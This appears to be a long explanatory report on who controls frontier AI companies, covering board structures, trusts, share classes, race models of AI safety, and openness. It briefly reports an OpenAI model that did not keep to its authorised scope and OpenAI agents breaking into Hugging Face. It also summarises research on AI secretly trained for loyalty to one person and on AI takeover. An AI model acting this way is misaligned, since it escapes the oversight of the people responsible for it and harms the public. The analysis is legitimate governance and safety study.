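In July 2026, a Delaware court considered for the first time what this balancing means when control of a company changes hands. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends money to international students, was short of cash. Two of its lenders offered a deal that could give them 85% of the company at a low price per share. Other shareholders sued, saying that the directors had not looked hard enough for a better deal. The court dismissed the case, according to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court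 of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026). It held that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to get the highest price. The law protects their decision if they were informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it.

This gives directors a lot of freedom but no guidance on how to use it. The lenders were the immediate winners in MPower's case, and the shareholders' complaint did not mention the students' interests.

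People harmed by an AI system cannot use this law to make the directors consider them. *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023), a section of the Delaware Code, lets only shareholders sue over how the directors balance these interests. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At the end of Anthropic's first day of trading, $2 million bought about 20,600 of its shares, so a rich person who cared about safety could qualify to sue, but would still have to overcome the protection that defeated MPower's shareholders. Outsiders may also find it hard to learn how the directors balanced these interests. The company must report on this to its shareholders at least every two years, but the Delaware Code leaves public access to the report up to the company's own rules.

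### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

In 2023 OpenAI had a stricter arrangement, in which a nonprofit board controlled the commercial arm and investors had no vote on who sat on the board. Even Microsoft, which had promised billions, had no seat. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal power to do this.

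More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Many of them had money at stake because they were about to sell some of their shares at a high price. Investors also pressed for his return. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

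If the review is right, accounts that say investors overruled a safety decision are wrong. The episode does show how little a board's legal power can achieve. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make 700 employees stay. Microsoft owned the computers those employees worked on and had a licence to OpenAI's technology. If the directors had held out, the same people might have built the same models at Microsoft, leaving the board in charge of a company with almost no staff.

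### What the attorneys general demanded

State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and based in California. OpenAI needed both states' attorneys general not to object to its October 2025 restructuring, and they used this to set conditions.

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove every director of the company, although it owns only about a quarter of the shares. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to change its safety procedures or stop a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

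These powers are much stronger than any that public benefit status gives, but many of the same people sit on both boards, so the Foundation's directors would largely have to remove themselves to replace the company's. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with this overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still prefers the settlement to earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have given out grants.

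The overlap has a few exceptions. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. In July, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, it added the heads of Bank of New York Mellon and the Brazilian digital bank Nubank to its own board, Asianet Newsable reported.

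Altman, or someone he designates, normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal group has assessed the risks. If the committee disagrees, it has to step in. That would be awkward if the company had already announced the model and customers were waiting for it.

The conditions may not last. Fortune (2026) quotes Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to relax the agreement should the company's structure make it hard to sell shares. Both attorneys general are elected, and their successors may be more or less interested in AI.

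### Anthropic's five kinds of shares

Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had the same opportunity to set conditions. It relies on a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic on the design as lawyers, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees are experts with no financial interest in the company, and they gradually gained the power to elect most of its board. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, is one of them.

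When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it separated votes from money almost completely.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders run | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
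| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, with legal exceptions | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The seven founders hold a single special share, and a majority of them decides how to cast its votes. Four people can therefore outvote all the other shareholders on general matters. The investors who bought shares in the record public sale received, by a rough calculation, 3% of the general votes.

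The board has seven seats. Shareholders elect Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and one other director, so in practice the founders choose all three. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust can elect only three of the other four on its own. It nominates the fourth, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

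Nasdaq normally requires every member of a nominating committee to be an independent director, but it exempts companies that one holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on its nominating committee, which limits the trust's power.

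If the trust and the committee disagreed about the fourth director, the seat might stay empty. One of the trust's four directors resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors from the trust and three others. Under the rules of the time, Dario Amodei could usually break a tie, so for several months the trust could not have outvoted him even if all its directors had agreed.

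The trust also has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit points out. It would have to elect directors willing to do it.

Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped select the first trustees. Hibbard wanted the people who build advanced AI to recognise that they act on behalf of everyone. The trustees come close to accepting that role, but the people they act for cannot choose them, remove them or take them to court. Morley and colleagues explain that only the company and certain large, long-standing groups of shareholders can enforce the trust's terms.

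### How to get rid of the trust

Under the original 2023 rules, a sufficiently large majority of Anthropic's shareholders could change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the shareholders disliked.

Fried (2026) calls this power a "kill switch" and thinks investors were wise to want one. OpenAI and Anthropic both let people whom the investors did not choose decide how much profit to give up for the mission. Fried knows of only one earlier example of this arrangement, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board protect the company's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories.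 Several American states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever then transferred the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling there. Fried concludes that the board harmed the investors and achieved the opposite of its mission.

Ben & Jerry's is a single case from another industry, so it is weak evidence about AI. Unilever also owned the company outright and could work around its independent board, whereas nobody owns Anthropic in that way. But Fried and the safety-minded critics agree that after the switch the trust would last only as long as most investors tolerated it, though they disagree about whether that was good.

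The listing changed the rules for dissolving the trust, which now requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the voting shareholders, according to NPR. Investors can no longer dissolve it alone, and any one founder can prevent it. If the founders' 50.1% counts in the shareholders' vote, the seven can dissolve the trust without anyone else's support. Roberto Tallarita, also of Harvard Law School, told NPR how the founders and employees could unite against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Many of those employees now hold a fortune in Anthropic shares, so a long delay could cost them a lot of money.

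This power may matter even if the founders never use it, because a trustee who knows they could use it has a reason to avoid a confrontation.

### Founders with ten votes a share

Anthropic's founders are unusual mainly in sharing control among seven people. Founders of large technology companies often keep special shares with ten votes each, while the public gets one vote per share. A founder can then control a company by owning just over one-eleventh of it, since:

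1/11 of the shares × 10 votes = 10/11 of the shares × 1 vote

Mark Zuckerberg has owned about 13% of Meta in recent years, but his shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, so he has about 60% of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a little over half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, also concentrated power with Musk when it went public in 2026, according to The Straits Times.

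Zuckerberg could therefore close and reopen Meta's models without asking the other shareholders. A founder with a majority of the votes can ignore investors who want more caution as easily as those who want more profit. For years Meta resisted shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue.

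Zuckerberg, Page and Brin would lose control if they sold enough of their shares, but Anthropic's special share keeps its 50.1% of the vote even if the founders give most of their wealth away. A founder who quits, dies or sells too many shares can still lose their place in the group, and the special votes begin to expire when only two founders or their chosen successors remain. After that, shareholders will elect directors in three groups for three-year terms, so an outsider would need at least two annual elections to replace most of the board.

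### DeepMind tries to leave Google

DeepMind's founders found it hard to gain independence after selling their company. When Google bought it in 2014, they obtained a promise of an ethics board and no military use of their technology. They then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, similar to a charity's, that would keep Google paying for the research but no longer fully controlling it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

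Google had little reason to agree to DeepMind's request for more independence. It was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on DeepMind and would have been paying for something that others could withhold from it. DeepMind's founders had sold their shares, so they had no votes to bargain with. They could have threatened to leave with their staff, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023, but they would have needed to find another company that had enough computers and would hire them. In 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

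### When caution costs money

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause developing more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Semafor and other outlets reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would be left ahead.

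Neither the trust nor the directors' duty to balance interests prevented the change. The trustees may have agreed with it, so it does not prove that they were powerless. But it came nine months before the company had public shareholders, which suggests that competition can weaken a safety promise without pressure from the stock market.

In April, by contrast, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, which probably cost it some sales. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that having the trust and the founders aligned helped, but that Anthropic also felt it was leading at the time. A company loses less by delaying a release when no competitor is about to overtake it, so the decision is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if it were behind.

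OpenAI's clearest case came in September, when The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI was trying to raise $30 billion at the time, and a successful new product would have helped. But its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and another attack would have frightened investors. It isn't publicly known whether the safety committee demanded the delay or Altman and his colleagues decided on it themselves.

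No trustees or safety committee are publicly known to have stopped a release that the chief executive wanted. Anthropic's rules may not require the chief executive to ask the board before a release. The board has a safety and risk committee, but Frazier said he had not seen any explicit rule that reserves release decisions for the board. Fan and Nguyen, in a law-review article on AI start-ups, propose changing company law to require a safety committee on the board. That would make such committees harder to abolish, but a committee also needs the power to stop a release, as OpenAI's has, and members willing to use it.

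At the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make Anthropic's models safe. He said the company, which had already faced plenty of political pressure, would not bend to it or to business pressure.

### The Pentagon

Anthropic began supplying Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through the software company Palantir in November 2024. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use Claude. Anthropic refused to allow its use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. Negotiations failed in February, and the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security", a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy could exploit.

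The label went further than a customer taking its business elsewhere, because it could also discourage other Pentagon contractors from using Claude. The government was in effect punishing a developer for putting conditions on its own product. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a research page for investors.

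If that account is right, the founders resisted the government and a court supported them. This is reassuring to anyone who thinks Anthropic's limits were sensible, but less so to anyone who thinks elected officials, rather than seven founders, should decide how a country's army uses AI. Both views are reasonable, and the court did not have to choose between them to find that the government had retaliated unlawfully.

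The government has more effective powers when it acts within the law. In June its export controls forced Anthropic to cut off customers, which no shareholder or trustee has done. These powers mostly let officials forbid something or make it expensive, but they do not give the government a say in what Anthropic trains next or when Anthropic releases it.

### The people behind "the company"

Critics fear that a closed model gives control to "the company", which mostly means its founders and top executives. Ordinary shareholders have the weakest claim to control. They cannot outvote the founders at Anthropic, Meta or Alphabet, and they cannot choose the directors at OpenAI. Most shareholders can do little except sell their shares, so they lack the power that Hibbard feared the owners of advanced AI would have.

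Altman has no special votes, so his position is less secure than Zuckerberg's. He returned in 2023 because his employees and investors wanted him back, and they might not support him again. Anthropic's founders have more formal protection, as long as they agree with one another. The trustees and OpenAI's safety committee could still prove to be a serious check, but so far the public can judge them mainly by their legal powers.

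## Does openness make an AI race more dangerous, or power less concentrated?

A handful of founders and executives control the most capable closed models. If they published everything they knew, they would lose some of that power. But their competitors would catch up, and a company with competitors close behind has less time to be careful. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, weighed these effects soon after OpenAI started as an open nonprofit.

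Bostrom judged openness by its effect on two problems. The *control problem* is how to make a very advanced AI do what its designers intend. The *political problem* is how to get the people who have such an AI to use it for the common good.

### What a developer can be open about

| What the developer publishes | Main effect | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Useful methods spread, and competitors catch up | Good at first, doubtful close to superintelligence |
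| Safety techniques | Every developer can use them | Clearly good, if they reveal little else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Society can prepare, but competitors learn how close the race is | Mixed |
| Goals, plans and governance | Outsiders can check them, and competitors may trust the developer more | Generally good |

Bostrom thought almost any increase in openness would do some good in the short term, because copying software costs next to nothing. The effect on later research is harder to predict. A law that made all companies publish their methods might give them less reason to pay for research. A single laboratory that chooses to publish doesn't weaken other laboratories' reasons to fund research, so he guessed that its openness would speed research up.

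Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, suggested dividing an AI's source code. A developer could publish the part that defines the AI's goals and withhold the part that makes it good at achieving them. The public could then check the goals without being able to build the AI. This would be difficult with today's models, because their behaviour comes from training and no short piece of code contains their goals.

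### A smaller lead leaves less time

If everyone has the same methods, developers differ mainly in their computers and data, so more of them will be close to the leader. Bostrom thought this would make the control problem harder.

First, the leader may need to pause, because some safety work may be possible only once the rest of the system exists. If this work takes six months and the nearest competitor is two months behind, a leader that stops to do it will lose the lead, perhaps to a developer that skips it. Second, a safe system may be a worse product. In Bostrom's example, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, so only a developer with a large lead could use the safe one and stay ahead.

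A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include a reckless one. If each independently has a 10% chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 19% with two competitors and 88% with twenty.

Openness also helps with safety, because outsiders can look for mistakes. Outsiders can make the AI more powerful too, but Bostrom thought their help might benefit safety more. A team soon finds out if its system doesn't work, whereas it can go on believing that an unsafe system is safe. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, similarly argues that safety comes from correcting errors and that too few scientists can now work at the frontier without joining a secretive laboratory.

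### The race as a model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already put the argument about leads into mathematics. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability, and the team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down:

score = capability − safety

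The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

The model also includes *enmity*, which measures how much a team minds another team winning. An enmity of 0 means a team is as happy with another team's success as with its own, and 1 means it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

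When two teams know each other's capabilities, their enmity is 1 and one leads by 0.2, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2. If it chose 0.5, the follower could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3, and would prefer the resulting 70% chance of disaster to losing. If the leader chooses 0.2, the follower could overtake only by taking no precautions at all, which guarantees a disaster, so it has nothing to gain.

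The same reasoning works for other values. The follower can win with a safety level of (leader's safety − lead), and this is also what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (leader's safety) × (1 − enmity). The two are equal when:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

If the result is more than 1, the leader can be completely safe.

| Lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
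|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues also averaged the risk over all the leads a team might have by chance. If capabilities lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, their formula gives a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five, because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams alone. They were surprised to find that knowing about capabilities makes disaster more likely. If no team knew anyone's capability, including its own, the figures would be 50% and 80%. This is one reason Bostrom had mixed feelings about publishing capabilities.

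### What the model leaves open

If publication cuts the lead from 0.6 to 0.2 and enmity stays at 1, the chance of disaster doubles from 40% to 80%. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technology among the ways to reduce enmity. If publication also reduced enmity to 0.25, the chance of disaster would instead fall to 20%. Bostrom likewise thought that competitors who expected to share in the benefits would have less reason to rush. Either side can therefore cite the model, and nobody has a good way to measure enmity between AI companies.

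The effect of openness also depends on who publishes. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If the second team publishes everything, the third catches up with it, but the leader is still 0.3 ahead and can be as careful as before. If the leader publishes everything, all three are level and no team can take precautions without falling behind. The companies that release the best open-weight models today are mostly followers, so their releases should reduce the leader's lead less than Bostrom's argument might suggest.

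The percentages mean little, because the model assumes that a project without precautions always ends in disaster. If such a project ended in disaster only one time in ten, a lead of 0.2 at full enmity would give an 8% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.6 would give 4%. The larger lead would still halve the risk, but both risks would be far lower than in the model.

Other assumptions affect the direction of the result as well as its size. The model treats every precaution as a loss of speed. In the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race*, a reader objected that teams may need some safety for their systems to be effective at all. Customers will not pay for an AI that deletes their files. The reader also suggested adding a government regulator, which could set a minimum level of safety for everyone. The model also assumes a single race with a single winner, so nobody can learn from a small accident.

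### Whether openness spreads power

Bostrom agreed with OpenAI's founders that openness makes one developer less likely to keep all the benefits of advanced AI, but he was less sure who would gain instead.

Suppose building the AI takes five new ideas. A lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each one, and a large laboratory has a 50% chance. If everyone works in secret, the laboratory is 5⁵ = 3,125 times as likely to find all five. If others have already published four of the ideas, it is only five times as likely to find the last one. So if the obstacle is a lack of ideas, openness gives small groups a much better chance of building the AI, including groups that nobody would choose to put in charge.

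If computers are the scarce resource, openness instead gives more power to the rich companies and governments that have the most of them. Bostrom did not know in 2017 whether computers would be the scarce resource, but the cost of frontier models since then suggests that they are, at least so far.

*Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) argues that claims about "open" AI often leave out how few companies dominate the industry. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in the *Wisconsin Law Review*, add that technology giants can use openness to entrench their power. They describe AI as a stack of components, from computing power to labour, that different people control. A company can give one component away and still charge for another, as Nvidia does.

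Musk and Altman also hoped that if many people had AIs, the rest would stop the few that went wrong. Bostrom doubted this, because developers who share code may build AIs with the same flaw, and these could all fail together. Competition among many AIs also does not mean that any of them will look after people. Bostrom compared this to the case of other human species, which once lived alongside *Homo sapiens* and gained little from competition among modern humans.

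Bostrom also worried about a world with many independent powers. If a future technology makes attack much easier than defence, such as an engineered microbe that anyone can make and nobody can stop, then each additional group with access to it makes a catastrophe more likely. Preventing this might require a single authority that can decide for the whole world, which he calls a *singleton*. Openness makes both a singleton and rule by a small group less likely, but someone could want the first and oppose the second, because a singleton could be a democratic institution.

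### Present people and future generations

Bostrom's verdict on openness depends on whose lives count. Nearly 1% of the world's people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths and openness brought it forward by a year, someone who cares only about people alive today could accept almost one extra percentage point of extinction risk in exchange, because waiting the extra year would lead to about as many expected deaths among them.

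Someone who gives future people equal weight would refuse. If a thousand times as many people could live in the future as are alive now, extinction would be a thousand times worse on this view, while a one-year delay would hardly matter.

How people should feel about a close race also depends on whether they are thinking only of present people or of all future generations. A person would gain a great deal from even a small share of an enormously rich future, but much less from enlarging that share. Someone thinking only of present people might therefore accept a riskier race to make it more likely that everybody gets something. If the aim is to protect all future generations, Bostrom thought a closer race would probably be harmful overall, because the leader would lose the ability to slow down. He called his conclusions tentative and did not expect a little more openness to change the speed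 of progress by much.

A developer could try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing early and stopping later. Its early work would have spread anyway by the time the race became dangerous. But Bostrom pointed out that if the developer can stop whenever it likes, nobody can rely on it to share advanced AI, which was a main reason to want openness. OpenAI's founders had privately chosen this plan, and their critics later complained about roughly the same problem.

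### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

The blogger Scott Alexander had made a less cautious case against openness in December 2015, in the Slate Star Codex post that OpenAI's founders discussed by email. He imagined rich people in the 1920s who fear that one country will get the atomic bomb first. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from car parts and send instructions to every household. This prevents anyone from monopolising the bomb, but anyone who builds it slightly wrong will destroy half the planet.

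When a journalist asked Altman and Musk what would happen if "Dr. Evil" used their AI, Altman answered that many good AIs would contain him. Alexander thought that worrying about Dr. Evil was a mistake, because it assumed that somebody would be able to control a superintelligence. He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who does not and is therefore faster. Dr. Good can win only if he has better researchers, and he loses that advantage if he publishes what they find.

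Alexander's argument is strongest if AI improves suddenly, which he called a "hard takeoff". He thought this could happen because evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but humans took only tens of thousands of years to get from spears to nuclear weapons. He accepted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control.

He considered monopoly a much smaller danger than extinction. Microsoft once seemed certain to dominate computing, but Google and Apple overtook it. Governments break up or regulate companies that become too powerful. The United States was briefly the only country with nuclear weapons, but it made little use of that advantage after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Even if a company did take over the world, he would rather live under Google's co-founder Larry Page than see everybody die.

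Extinction would be worse, but the comparison also depends on how likely each outcome is and how much publication changes the odds. The American example is encouraging, though it is a single case and the monopoly lasted only four years. Hibbard replied in 2016 that the computing power required would make a sudden takeoff unlikely, and asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good was good. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, another post from OpenAI's early years, agreed with Alexander and argued that OpenAI had made DeepMind more dangerous by becoming a credible competitor.

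Alexander has since partly changed his mind, and wrote in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that he was neutral about open-weight models. In 2015 he had assumed that AI would consist of algorithms, so anyone with a copy could become a leading developer. In fact, people with an open-weight model can use it but mostly cannot afford to build its successor. He estimated that the best closed models were about six months ahead of open ones, and thought that if the closed models were safe, this lead would leave time to prepare for a dangerous open one.

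He also came to take the other side's fear more seriously, writing that open weights might determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, similarly warns of a "digital feudalism" in which users cannot inspect, adapt or control the services they rely on.

### How a small group could seize power

Alexander's confidence in 2015 that governments would restrain a powerful company depends on people being willing to obey the government over the company. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how advanced AI could change this. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey, but AI systems that do those jobs could be loyal to one person.

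They describe three dangers. A president could demand that military and government AIs follow his instructions above anyone else's. The head of an AI company could secretly train its systems to serve him, and those systems could then build the same loyalty into their successors, including ones the army later buys. A few people could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into the army's computers.

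The third danger is the one most closely connected with closed development. Davidson and colleagues estimate how large such a hidden workforce might be by 2030:

10²³ calculations a second ÷ 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ per human brain = 1 million to 10 billion workers

The first number is a forecast of the largest AI company's computing power, and the others are estimates of what a brain does. The result assumes that AI will use computing as efficiently as a brain, and today's systems are far from able to stage a coup. But a company's executives might, without planning a coup, restrict a new model to themselves for ordinary reasons, such as security, and later find that they have abilities no government can match.

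Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to share their best capabilities with several independent groups, so that nobody has them alone. But they also want strong security to stop people from using versions without safeguards, which is impossible once the weights are published. A legislature, a court and an outside auditor could each have access to a closed model. Auditors might also need to see its weights and training data, since secret loyalties could be very hard to find from the outside.

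Publishing the weights would help outsiders look for secret loyalties and would give everyone the same model, but someone with a thousandth of the company's chips could put only about a thousandth as many copies to work. Openness is therefore a partial defence against a coup, and sharing access would work better if the people given access also had enough computing power to use it.

Fears of a small group seizing power and of uncontrolled AI also overlap. In the LessWrong discussion *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter pointed out that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with that power and cannot easily use other people to supervise it. If the AI has goals of its own, the plotters will have made it much easier for the AI to take over.

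### Whether leads bought caution in 2026

Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 fits the race model fairly well. It dropped its promise to pause because a careful company that stopped might fall behind, and it withheld Mythos Preview when it apparently thought it was ahead. Judging by GLM-5.3's results on Chrome, that lead gave defenders roughly four months.

OpenAI fits the race model less well. With strong competitors close by, the company should have hurried to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but it shelved it, probably in part because of the attack on Hugging Face. Real developers can become more careful after a small disaster, a possibility the race model leaves out.

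A company with a lead also may not use it to be careful. It could spend the extra months training an even more powerful model instead. With a six-month lead, Dr. Amoral would finish six months earlier and take no more care.

Activists who want AI development to pause propose instead that everyone slow down together, so that no careful company falls behind. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggested in 2013 that teams that trust one another could agree to take more precautions than the race would otherwise allow. According to Astral Codex Ten, most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral about open weights, though a few have proposed policies that would rule them out as a side effect.

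A joint pause would have to include the developers of open-weight models. If only the companies with closed models stopped for six months, open-weight developers could mostly catch up, and the closed companies would start again with less room for caution. Open-weight developers might slow down without new closed models to learn from, but a company deciding whether to pause can't count on that.
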